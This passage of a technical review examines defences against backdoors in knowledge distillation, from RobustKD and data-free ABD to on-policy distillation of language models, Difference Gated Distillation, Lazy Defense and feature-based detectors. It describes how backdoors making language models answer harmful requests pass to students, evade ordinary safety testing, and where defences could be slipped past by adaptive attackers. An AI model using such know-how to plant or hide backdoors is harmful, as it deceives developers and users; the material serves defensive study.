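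A defender could still use accuracy on clean images as a stopping rule, but it doesn't measure how much of the backdoor remains. The defender could also reconstruct a possible trigger with a scanner such as Neural Cleanse and use it in place of the real one to measure ASR. Nobody appears to have tried this with RobustKD, and it would fail whenever the scanner missed the real trigger.

### A teacher trained to keep variance low

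An attacker who knows that a defence reduces feature variance can train the teacher to have low variance from the start. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding to *CheatKD* a loss term that penalises feature variance. The next table gives paired results, in per cent, for each CIFAR-100 student of a WRN 28-4 teacher. All results are with RobustKD applied.

| Student | ASR, standard *CheatKD* | ASR, low-variance *CheatKD* | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, low-variance |
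|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN 16-4 | 13.32 | 16.14 | 78.36 | 77.12 |
| WRN 28-2 | 10.94 | 19.43 | 76.02 | 76.85 |
| WRN 16-2 | 4.32 | 14.42 | 74.57 | 75.98 |
| ResNet 56 | 3.31 | 12.86 | 74.26 | 77.17 |

Average ASR roughly doubled, from 8.0% to 15.7%. It rose most sharply for the two students that had the lowest ASR against the standard attack, more than tripling for WRN 16-2 and nearly quadrupling for ResNet 56. Much of the protection RobustKD gave these two students therefore depended on the attacker not having prepared for the defence.

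Chen and colleagues conclude that RobustKD still removes 75% of the backdoor. Their experiment can't support such a figure, because they did not distil the low-variance teacher without RobustKD. The teacher's ASR was 91%, but the added loss term may have made the backdoor harder to pass on. If ordinary distillation had produced students with an ASR of 30%, RobustKD would have removed only about half of the backdoor that students would otherwise inherit.

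Three of the four students were more accurate than under the standard attack, although the paper reports that the attack lowers student accuracy. The teacher's accuracy was only 75.5%, compared with 78% to 81% for the WRN 28-4 teachers in the other CIFAR-100 experiments, and all four students outperformed it. A developer who knows what accuracy to expect from this architecture might notice the difference.

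Adding one loss term is a limited test of the defence. The attacker in this experiment does not simulate the mask or the distillation that follows, although the RobustKD code is public. The researchers do not report how much the term reduced variance, and they did not test it with the latent backdoor attack or on another dataset. A stronger attacker would include RobustKD in the teacher's training and optimise for the ASR of the resulting student. The results above are best read as a lower bound on what an informed attacker could achieve.

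### Other kinds of distillation and other backdoors

RobustKD works on features, so developers cannot use it as it stands for response-based distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's outputs, or for relation-based distillation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose adding the variance loss to the loss functions of those methods, but they report no experiment testing this.

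The gap matters because backdoors pass through all three types of distillation. With a ResNet-34 teacher on a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the weak trigger in *BackWeak* had attack success rates of 70% to 81% on students trained with response-based distillation. A developer who switches to response-based distillation can no longer use RobustKD and still inherits most of the backdoor.

*BackWeak* would also be a good test of the variance signal. When the attackers fine-tuned the teacher more aggressively, its ASR was 100%, but its students' ASR was about 4%. The paper attributes this to aggressive training separating the backdoor from the teacher's ordinary features, while gentle training blends it into them. If so, the backdoors that survive distillation best may make features look the least unusual.

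Lee and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to patterns already common in clean photographs, presents the same difficulty. In one version of the attack, the teacher's four most important backdoor channels ranked at the 79th percentile for their contribution on clean images. A mask that suppressed such channels would presumably damage ordinary classification too. Lee and colleagues tested several defences against their attack, but not RobustKD.

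RobustKD assumes that the distillation images are clean. In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the teacher is clean and the images are poisoned, so the teacher's features contain no backdoor to remove. The cross-entropy loss would even push the mask toward the attacker's labels.

Total variance may be a poor measure to use for language models. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that the difference between a base model and its backdoored, fine-tuned version accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of activation variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning. If that difference is unrelated to the base model's activations, fine-tuning would raise total variance by about 5% at most, far less than the 30% reported for image classifiers. The backdoor was still detectable, but only with a tool that examined the difference itself, which requires the original base model.

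### Replication and related methods

No independent team appears to have replicated the RobustKD results. Because the paper's tables are inconsistent with each other, a replication would be more useful than another variant of the method. It would need several clean and backdoored teachers, a fixed mask strength chosen without the trigger, and the two control students described above. It would also be useful to test SCAR, whose backdoor is dormant in the teacher.

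Later defences that use related signals mostly clean a model without making it smaller. *UNIT* tightens the distribution of each neuron's activations to target the large values that triggers produce. Wu and colleagues distil from a backdoored teacher, but their student is a copy of the same size and the method needs some poisoned examples. A developer could in principle apply either method to the teacher and then distil the result, but this would add the step that RobustKD was meant to avoid.

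*PBP* (2024), a defence for malware classifiers, addresses the missing trigger more directly. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations and store their mean and variance from training. If the training set was poisoned, those stored values reflect triggered inputs as well as clean ones. *PBP* trains a new model from scratch to reproduce the stored values. It treats the neurons that change most during this training as likely backdoor neurons and builds a mask for them.

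The defender thus gets some information about triggered inputs without having any examples of them. A developer with an untrusted teacher cannot fully rely on the stored values, however, because the supplier could recompute them on clean data before publishing the model.

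## Filtering the teacher's signal during distillation

RobustKD alters the features that the student copies. A developer can also choose which inputs the teacher answers or replace answers that look suspicious. This filtering matters most when the developer has no fixed set of trusted examples. In data-free distillation, an algorithm generates the inputs, and in on-policy distillation, the student generates the text that the teacher scores.

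### Distilling without the original data

NAD and RobustKD both need clean examples, so a developer who has only the teacher can't use them. Hong and colleagues, who found that backdoors can transfer through synthetic images, designed Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD) for this case.

On CIFAR-10, only some of the ten backdoors tested transferred to students that trained on generated images, but on GTSRB every backdoor tested did. On photographs of faces, one trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.6%, though only after 10,000 rounds of training.

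Hong and colleagues observe that triggers spread across the whole image tend not to transfer without real data. A developer should not rely on this, because the Trojan watermark trigger, which they also describe as distributed, had an attack success rate of 94% on the student.

### Shuffling the teacher's channels

The first part of ABD, the Shuffling Vaccine, looks for synthetic images that might set off the teacher's backdoor. It borrows a test that Cai and colleagues devised in 2022 for finding backdoored models. An ordinary image activates many channels in a network's later layers, whereas a trigger tends to activate a few channels very strongly. The defender copies the teacher and randomly shuffles the channels in each of the copy's last five convolutional layers. This usually changes the prediction for an ordinary image but often leaves the prediction for a triggered image the same.

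The suspicion score compares the shuffled copy $\tilde T$ with the original teacher $T$:

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means that shuffling barely changed the output, which makes the image suspicious. In one test, the score ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 98.4% of the time. The case for the score rests on this result more than on theory, since it isn't obvious why a strong signal should still lead to the attacker's class after moving to other channels.

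What the defender does with suspicious images depends on where the images come from. Some methods train a generator to produce images on which the teacher and the student $S$ disagree. ABD gives the generator a second goal:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\phi(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde T(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is 1 if the teacher and its shuffled copy predict the same class for $x$, and 0 otherwise. The second term discourages the generator from producing images on which the two agree.

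Other methods use a fixed set of images, such as patches cut from one large picture, so ABD cannot steer how the images are generated. Instead, it divides the distillation loss of suspicious patches by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$, for example, a suspicious patch counts a tenth as much as the others. ABD keeps these patches because deleting them would leave the student with less data and could lead to overfitting.

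Some random shuffles fail to expose a trigger, so the defender has to test each one first. The defender runs data-free distillation once, keeps some of the images, and counts how many score more than three standard deviations below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 0.1% of the images would score that low. ABD accepts a shuffle if more than 2% do, and stops after eight failed attempts. In the paper's test, about 22% of shuffles qualified. At that rate, if attempts are independent, all eight would fail about 14% of the time, even with a backdoored teacher.

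### Training the student to ignore its worst disturbance

The second part, Self-Retrospection, works on the student near the end of training, when it may already have learned some of the backdoor:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x_i|\theta)\,\|\,S(x_i+\delta|\theta)\big)$$

The inner step searches for a single small disturbance $\delta$ that changes the student's outputs as much as possible when added to every image. The outer step adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ so that adding $\delta$ no longer changes the outputs. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, but the method works only if the trigger is among the disturbances that change the outputs most.

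Hong and colleagues tested shuffling and Self-Retrospection separately on two triggers, without first screening the shuffles. When the trigger was a grid pattern in the corner, the student's attack success rate (ASR) was 88% with no defence, 0.3% with shuffling alone and 76% with Self-Retrospection alone. For the Trojan watermark, ASR fell from 94% to 57% with shuffling, 44% with Self-Retrospection and 22.5% with both. Neither part is dependable alone, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which one is needed.

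### What the defence costs

The next table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for students trained on generated images with and without ABD. For comparison, the last column of each group gives results for students distilled on 10,000 clean images. The final row averages the results over all ten triggers, including five not shown.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, ABD | ASR, clean images | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ABD | Accuracy, clean images |
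|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets grid | 96.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 71.9 | 68.3 | 74.6 |
| Trojan 3×3 square | 96.8 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 72.9 |
| Trojan watermark | 93.9 | 22.5 | 11.1 | 82.7 | 78.2 | 77.5 |
| Blend | 74.4 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 78.0 |
| Invisible pattern | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 82.0 | 70.7 | 77.2 |
| *Average of ten* | 48.3 | 11.1 | 4.7 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 75.8 |

ABD removes most of the backdoor that would otherwise transfer, but at an ASR of 33% the backdoor still works. The defence also lowers accuracy by about six points on average, even when there is nothing to remove. The invisible pattern did not transfer without the defence, yet ABD lowered accuracy by 11 points. With a deeper teacher, the BadNets grid had a student ASR of only 4.6% without the defence. ABD raised it to 10.7% and lowered accuracy by seven points, although the paper reports this case as a success.

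The loss of accuracy also varies with the source of the images. For students that trained on patches, ABD reduced the watermark's ASR from 100% to 22% but lowered accuracy by 20 points. Students trained with CMI, a method that produces more realistic images, had the highest absolute accuracy, but they lost nine and five points in the two tests, while students of the simpler generator lost four to five. Hong and colleagues nevertheless state that CMI lost the least accuracy.

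Real images gave a lower average ASR and higher accuracy than ABD. A developer who can obtain even a fifth of a normal training set should probably use it. The source of those images then matters, as the poisoning attack by Ma and colleagues shows.

### Sorting synthetic images by how easily predictions change

*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies another kind of untrustworthy teacher, one trained to work well on one kind of image and give useless answers on another. Suppliers can train models this way to prevent others from reusing them for a new purpose. A backdoored teacher fits this description if triggered images are the second kind, and the paper's experiments include this case.

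The paper gives two reasons why generated images drift towards the second kind. One is the search for disagreement. The other is that many data-free methods reward images whose activations match the averages and variances stored in the teacher's batch normalisation layers. Those statistics come from all the teacher's training data, so they pull the generator towards a mixture of both kinds. *PBP* uses the same statistics to locate backdoor neurons, but here they help the backdoor transfer.

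The proposed defence, ATEsc, disturbs each synthetic image slightly in the direction most likely to change the teacher's prediction. Non-transferable teachers' predictions are much harder to change on the second kind of image. ATEsc therefore distils only from images whose prediction changes easily, and uses the rest as negative examples, training the student to differ from the teacher on them. Hong, Chen and colleagues report better accuracy and less transfer of the unwanted behaviour across three data-free methods and eight pairs of datasets.

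Shuffling, ATEsc and SCALE-UP's brightening all test for predictions that are unusually hard to change, so they may miss the same triggers. SCALE-UP failed against the weak trigger in *BackWeak*. A similar trigger might also pass the other two tests, but neither data-free paper tested one.

### Learning from text that the student writes

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's answer one token at a time. If $p$ is the student's distribution and $q$ the teacher's, the loss for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

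$$L = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Researchers call this the reverse divergence because the student's distribution comes first, whereas Hinton and colleagues' loss has the teacher's first. Developers like the method because it corrects the student on text that the student produces. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites the technical reports of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as examples of its use.

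A clean student refuses a harmful request with or without the trigger, so the teacher mostly scores refusals, and the student is never trained on a harmful answer written by the teacher. One might therefore expect the backdoor not to pass from teacher to student.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. They planted backdoors in Llama and Qwen teachers with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using words rare in general text as triggers. The main backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests. They then distilled each teacher on about 10,000 prompts. When 0.5% of the prompts (about 50) contained the trigger, the student's attack success rate was between 31.7% and 71.7%, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, it reached 89.2%.

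Backdoors with other purposes transferred too. At 2%, one that flips positive film reviews to negative had an ASR above 90% in all four pairs of models, and one that makes the student write like a pirate had an ASR of 69% to 77%.

Fu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with three conventional methods, using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model as teacher and student. The table shows average percentages when 2% of prompts contained the trigger. The last column is the ASR minus the false trigger rate (FTR).

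| Method | Who writes the text | ASR | FTR | ASR minus FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, reverse divergence | Student | 89.2 | 15.8 | 73.3 |
| Text only | Teacher | 56.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| Token probabilities, usual divergence | Teacher | 61.7 | 8.3 | 53.3 |
| Token probabilities, reverse divergence | Teacher | 53.3 | 16.7 | 36.7 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, which use the same loss but differ in who writes the text. The difference between ASR and FTR doubled when the student wrote the text. Both results have standard deviations of about 10 to 12 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

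Text-only distillation did not protect the student in this study because the distillation prompts included backdoor triggers. The teacher produced harmful answers to the triggered prompts, and the student learned to copy those answers. In the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, where text-only distillation did protect the student, the distillation prompts contained no backdoor examples.

Screening the student's text doesn't help much either, because the teacher's probabilities on harmless text can be enough to transfer the backdoor. Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer before the teacher scored the rest, and the attack success rate still rose with the share of triggered prompts, much as it did without the filter.

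### Removing or misdirecting the difference

To find out what carries the backdoor, Fu and colleagues paired each triggered prompt with a clean one of the same meaning. For the same partial answer, the teacher gives log-probabilities $\ell_T$ with the trigger and $\ell_C$ without it. These split into a shared part and a difference:

$$M = \frac{\ell_C + \ell_T}{2}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_C - \ell_T}{2}$$

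In the "removed" test, the student learns only from $M$, rescaled into probabilities, for both prompts. The "misdirected" test swaps the teacher's two answers in half of the pairs, so the differences stay as large as before but no longer point consistently towards the trigger.

Suppose the teacher can choose between only two tokens, one that starts a harmful answer and one that starts a refusal. It gives the harmful token a probability of 0.02 without the trigger and 0.50 with it. In the removed test, the student learns a probability of 0.125 both with and without the trigger. In the misdirected test, the student learns the original values from half of the pairs and the swapped values, 0.50 without the trigger and 0.02 with it, from the other half.

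The removed test brought the difference between the student's ASR and FTR close to zero in all four pairs of models. The misdirected test also reduced the difference, and in some settings the student responded more often without the trigger than with it. The second result is more convincing because it shows that large differences in the teacher's probabilities are harmless unless they coincide with the trigger. Neither test can be used as a defence, since both require knowing which prompts contain the trigger. In the example, the removed test also raises the probability of a harmful answer to the clean prompt from 0.02 to 0.125.

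The paper also derives how the difference acts on the student. Let $q_T$ and $q_C$ be the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger, and let $\delta(v) = \log\big(q_T(v)/q_C(v)\big)$ for a token $v$. Compared with the clean prompt, the triggered one raises the student's logit for $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$p(v)\,\big(\delta(v) - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p}[\delta(u)]\big)$$

The factor $p(v)$ makes learning slow at first. In the two-token example, the push towards the harmful token is 0.076 when the student gives that token a probability of 0.02, and 0.62, about eight times as strong, when the probability has risen to 0.20. The student therefore learns the backdoor faster once it has learned a little of it.

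This fits the experiments of Luo and colleagues, who added ten triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones and distilled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model into a clean copy of the same size. Student ASR was about 2% after eight passes through the data and 67% after 16. They attribute the delay to their version of the loss, which compares only the 16 tokens the student itself rates highest, so the teacher can't directly promote a harmful token until the student already finds it fairly likely. Fu and colleagues compared the whole vocabulary, which may be one reason their students acquired the backdoor in a single pass, but the two studies also used different models and triggers.

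After eight passes of distillation with 30 triggered prompts, Luo and colleagues' student answered 66% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it answered only 3.5%, down from 33% before distillation, so ordinary safety testing would have misled the developer into thinking the model had become much safer.

### Difference Gated Distillation

The removed test suggests a defence, provided that the developer can produce a clean version of a prompt without knowing the trigger. Difference Gated Distillation, which Fu and colleagues propose, does this by rewriting rare words:

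1. The developer sets aside all words that are common in general text. The remaining words are possible triggers.
2. A language model suggests replacements with the same meaning. After checks that the task and meaning have not changed, the developer has a rewritten prompt $x^R$.
3. The student answers the original prompt $x$.
4. At each position in the answer, the teacher computes two distributions for the next token, $q$ for the original prompt and $q^R$ for the rewritten one.
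5. The developer measures how far apart the two distributions are.
6. If the distance is above a threshold $\tau$, the student learns from $q^R$ at that position. Otherwise it learns from $q$.

In one of the paper's examples, a prompt mentions an article about an orchid and then asks the model to choose an animal. Changing "orchid" to "flower" shouldn't affect the choice. If it noticeably changes the teacher's probabilities, "orchid" was influencing the choice in a way it shouldn't.

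The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average $m = (q+q^R)/2$:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^R\,\|\,m)$$

It is zero for identical distributions and at most 0.693. The recommended threshold of 0.0025 is very strict. The table applies this threshold to three invented cases, each with two possible tokens, and lists the probabilities of the first token.

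| Original prompt | Rewritten prompt | Divergence | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.0005 | The original prompt |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.0029 | The rewritten prompt |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0021 | The original prompt |

In the third case, the trigger has made the token ten times as likely, but the gate lets the change through because both probabilities are small. The student's loss depends on the ratio between probabilities, so training still pushes the student in the attacker's direction. The push is weak while the student rarely uses the token, but it could add up over many prompts. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could exploit this weakness.

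### How well the gate works

Fu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier defences on the harmful-request backdoor. They again used the same Llama model as teacher and student, with triggers in 2% of the prompts. ONION, which Qi and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. Fine-mixing blends the weights of a suspect model with those of a clean one before fine-tuning. The other two are fine-pruning and fine-tuning on clean data.

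| Defence | Student ASR (%) | FTR (%) | ASR minus FTR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.17 | 15.83 | 73.33 |
| Difference Gated Distillation | 15.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| ONION | 30.83 | 21.67 | 9.17 |
| Fine-mixing | 40.83 | 23.33 | 17.50 |
| Fine-pruning | 50.83 | 25.00 | 25.83 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.00 | 31.67 | 23.33 |

Difference Gated Distillation has by far the lowest ASR, but ONION has a slightly smaller gap between ASR and FTR. The two gaps are too close to rank the defences by, however. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/120, which would fit three runs on 40 prompts each, and in that case the gaps differ by a single response.

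By the measure in the last column, ONION removed as much of the response to the trigger as the gate did. But without the trigger, students trained with ONION or any of the other three earlier defences answered more harmful requests than undefended students. The gate's students gave the fewest harmful answers both with and without the trigger, so on this evidence the gate is the better choice for a developer who wants a safe model.

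The gate also reduces the student's general ability. Fu and colleagues measured this at five thresholds with IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). All figures are percentages.

| Threshold | Student ASR | FTR | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 55.7 | 53.2 | 24.3 |
| 0.0025 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 35.2 |
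| 0.005 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 73.1 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| 0.01 | 31.7 | 5.8 | 75.0 | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| 0.02 | 40.0 | 9.2 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 35.4 |

At the recommended threshold, students scored seven points lower on IFEval and four points lower on MMLU than at the loosest threshold. The mathematics scores vary too much between runs to show a trend. The paper does not give scores for an undefended student, the comparison a developer needs. IFEval and MMLU scores were still rising at the loosest threshold, so the defense probably lowers them by more than these differences.

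Choosing a threshold raises the same problem as choosing RobustKD's mask strength, because the developer can see how much the defence reduces the model's performance but not the ASR. Fu and colleagues could see both, and they appear to have picked 0.0025 from the same results they report in the comparison, because the figures are identical. The same threshold might do worse on a new model or backdoor.

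The test also favours the defence, because the attack uses rare words as triggers and the defence begins by looking for rare words. Fu and colleagues tested it on one pair of models and one behaviour, and did not test it against an attacker who knows about the gate. There are no results for Luo and colleagues' trigger, or for meaningless strings like those used by Sumit and colleagues, which have no synonyms.

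The comparison does not include the simple alternative of rewriting the rare words and using the new prompts for both models, with no gate. If that worked equally well, the teacher would not have to process every answer twice.

### Slowing the student down

Luo and colleagues suggest a defence that does not depend on the kind of trigger. Lazy Defense uses the teacher's feedback only on the token the student wrote, and limits the strength of that feedback. The feedback is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.001, the feedback is −6.2. A limit of 1 reduces this to −1, so a single disagreement can't change the student very much.

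The table shows student ASR, in per cent, for Qwen models that trained on 1,000 clean and 50 triggered prompts.

| Teacher and student (billions of parameters) | Passes through the data | Top 16 tokens | Written token only | Lazy Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 1.5 | 12 | 91.3 | 18.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 → 1.5 | 16 | 96.1 | 80.4 | 20.2 |
| 3 → 3 | 8 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 45.0 |
| 3 → 3 | 12 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
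| 7 → 3 | 14 | 66.6 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| 7 → 7 | 8 | 82.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

Much of the delay comes from using only the written token, which a developer can do without any special defence. Limiting the feedback adds further delay in some cases but not in others. When teacher and student had 3 billion parameters each, the advantage had disappeared after 12 passes. Luo and colleagues accept that the method does not reliably prevent transfer, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

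Delaying the backdoor helps only if the developer stops training before the student learns it, and the developer can't track ASR to decide when to stop. In these experiments, though, the student learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests much earlier than it learned the backdoor. After four passes, the 3-billion-parameter students already answered only about 2% of such requests, while ASR was 16% with the top 16 tokens and about 2% with Lazy Defense. Stopping once refusals levelled off would have avoided most of the backdoor. This would not have worked for Fu and colleagues' students, which learned their backdoors in one pass. A student that is also learning mathematics or programming may also need longer training.

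### Triggers made of common words

Both on-policy studies put the trigger in the distillation prompts. According to the survey, the attack Luo and colleagues tested combines a compromised teacher with poisoned prompts, so their test does not cover distillation on clean prompts. A developer who writes their own prompts, or takes them from a source that outsiders cannot edit, should be much safer from a rare-word trigger.

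De Muri and colleagues' composite triggers consist of common words and don't need poisoned prompts. Nobody appears to have tested them in on-policy distillation, so what follows is inference.

Difference Gated Distillation would probably miss a trigger made of common words. Its first step excludes common words from rewriting, so the rewritten prompt would still contain the trigger. If the prompt had no rare words, the original and rewritten prompts would be identical, the divergence would be zero, and the student would receive the teacher's original probabilities. A rare word elsewhere in the prompt wouldn't help, since the rewriting would leave the trigger words in place.

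The developer could drop the first step and rewrite common words too, but the threshold would still be a problem because each word of a composite trigger shifts the teacher's probabilities only slightly, and many of these shifts could fall below 0.0025. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but greatly reduce general ability. Even with only rare words rewritten, the IFEval score was 22 points lower at a threshold of zero than at 0.02. Rewriting common words as well would more often change the teacher's answers for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, so the loss could be larger.

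ONION would have a similar problem, because a common word in a natural sentence doesn't look out of place. Lazy Defense makes no assumption about the trigger, so it would at least apply. But it only limits strong feedback, so it might have little effect on a backdoor that spreads through many small shifts.

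## Detecting trigger-induced anomalies in a model's features

A developer with access to a model's weights can look for triggers in the features that each input produces. A backdoored model assigns triggered inputs to the target class for a different reason than it assigns ordinary members, and the difference often shows in the intermediate layers. Detectors that use this difference check inputs but don't remove the backdoor. A developer can use them to filter poisoned examples out of a distillation set or to block triggered inputs after deployment.

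### The procedure

Most detectors for a model in use, whether teacher or student, follow the same five steps:

1. The developer runs trusted clean examples through the model and records their features.
2. The developer chooses one or more layers.
3. The developer fits a statistic that describes the clean features, such as their mean and spread.
4. The developer scores other clean examples, held back from step 3, and sets a threshold that only a small share of them exceed, often 5%.
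5. The developer scores each new input and flags it if its score is above the threshold.

A statistic fits the examples it was computed from better than it fits new ones, so without the held-back examples, the threshold would be too low and the detector would raise more false alarms than planned.

The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Two early methods need no trusted examples because they compare the training examples within each class.

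### Splitting each class into two clusters

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on data that may be poisoned. For each class, they reduce the last hidden layer's features to ten numbers per example and divide the examples into two clusters, each around its own centre.

The algorithm produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The paper compares three ways to decide on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews, each in a poisoned and a clean version.

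| Test | Sign of poisoning | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the cluster and classify its examples. Divide the number that get their given label by the number that get the most common other label | Ratio below 1 | 0–0.13 | 3.5–316 |
| Compare the sizes of the clusters | One cluster is much smaller | Smaller cluster has 9–29% of examples | Smaller cluster has 30–47% |
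| Silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters separate | High score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |

Retraining gives by far the clearest answer but takes the most computation. The silhouette score is less reliable than the paper suggests. The paper reports that a poisoned class always scored higher than the same class without poison, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

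With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the method's clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into clean and poisoned, compared with 59% when it clustered the raw pixels. But in every test, at least about 10% of the class was poisoned. If only 1% were poisoned, the best division into two clusters might well follow some natural difference among the clean examples.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues considered an attacker who alters the poisoned images so that their features resemble those of the target class. They doubted that a student trained on such images would respond to a plain trigger. The attack by Ma and colleagues gives some reason to worry that it would. In that attack, a clean teacher already misclassifies the poisoned images, and the students did respond to ordinary images with only the trigger added.

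Clustering also works poorly for detecting triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that included images with such triggers. This matters for attacks like SCAR, whose trigger starts as a pattern that already fools clean models.

### Finding the direction in which poisoned examples differ

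Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction instead of two clusters. For each class, they subtract the average features $\hat R$ from the features $R(x_i)$ of every example and find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The score of an example is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

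Poisoned examples that all differ from the clean ones in the same way spread the data out in that direction, so $v$ tends to point towards them. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

The paper proves that this works if the average features of the poisoned examples, $\mu_p$, are far enough from those of the clean examples, $\mu_c$:

$$\|\mu_c-\mu_p\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

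Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The distance must be about 8 times $\sigma$ if 10% of the class is poisoned, and about 24 times $\sigma$ if only 1% is. The condition is stricter than necessary, though. Tran and colleagues' published statistics for two CIFAR-10 backdoors imply distances of only about four and six times the spread of the clean features, and the method still removed nearly all the poison at that rate.

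They tested 18 backdoors on a ResNet, each once with 250 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000 and once with 500. After removal, at most 57 poisoned images remained in the 250-image tests and at most seven in the 500-image tests. In the test with 57 left, retraining reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 74% to 2%. In every experiment, ASR after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

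The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method then removes one and a half times that number from every class. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it discards 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, but a developer with a small distillation set may not be able to lose that many.

### Measuring distance in units of normal variation

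A detector for new inputs needs to know how far each one lies from clean features. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because clean features vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-c)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the input's feature vector and $c$ is the mean of the clean features. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

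Suppose a layer has two unrelated features, both with a mean of 0. The first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.04.

| Input's features | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | $\sqrt{1^2/1 + 1^2/0.04} = 5.1$ |
| (3, 0) | 3.0 | $\sqrt{3^2/1 + 0^2/0.04} = 3.0$ |

The first input is closer to the mean but more unusual, because its second feature is five standard deviations from its mean. A threshold of 4 would flag this input but not the other. RobustKD's feature variance could not distinguish them this way, since it does not account for how much each feature normally varies.

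### Combining the layers

In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) apply this distance to text classifiers. They first measured how well each of BERT's 12 layers separates triggered film reviews from clean ones. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that a triggered review lies further from the clean features than a clean review does, so 50 is no better than guessing.

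| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, rare word | 54.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BadNet, fixed sentence | 50.0 | 89.7 | 99.4 | 75.2 |
| RIPPLES | 50.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 51.8 |
| Layer-wise poisoning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 86.2 |
| Embedding poisoning | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.6 |
| Data-free embedding poisoning | 54.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 |

The last layer, which activation clustering uses, is a poor choice for most of these attacks. The best layer depends on the attack, which the developer does not know, so the researchers' detector, DAN, uses all of them:

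1. It uses 80% of the clean examples to estimate a mean for each class and one covariance matrix per layer.
2. It measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from each input to the nearest class mean. In the two-feature example, the scores would be 26 and 9.
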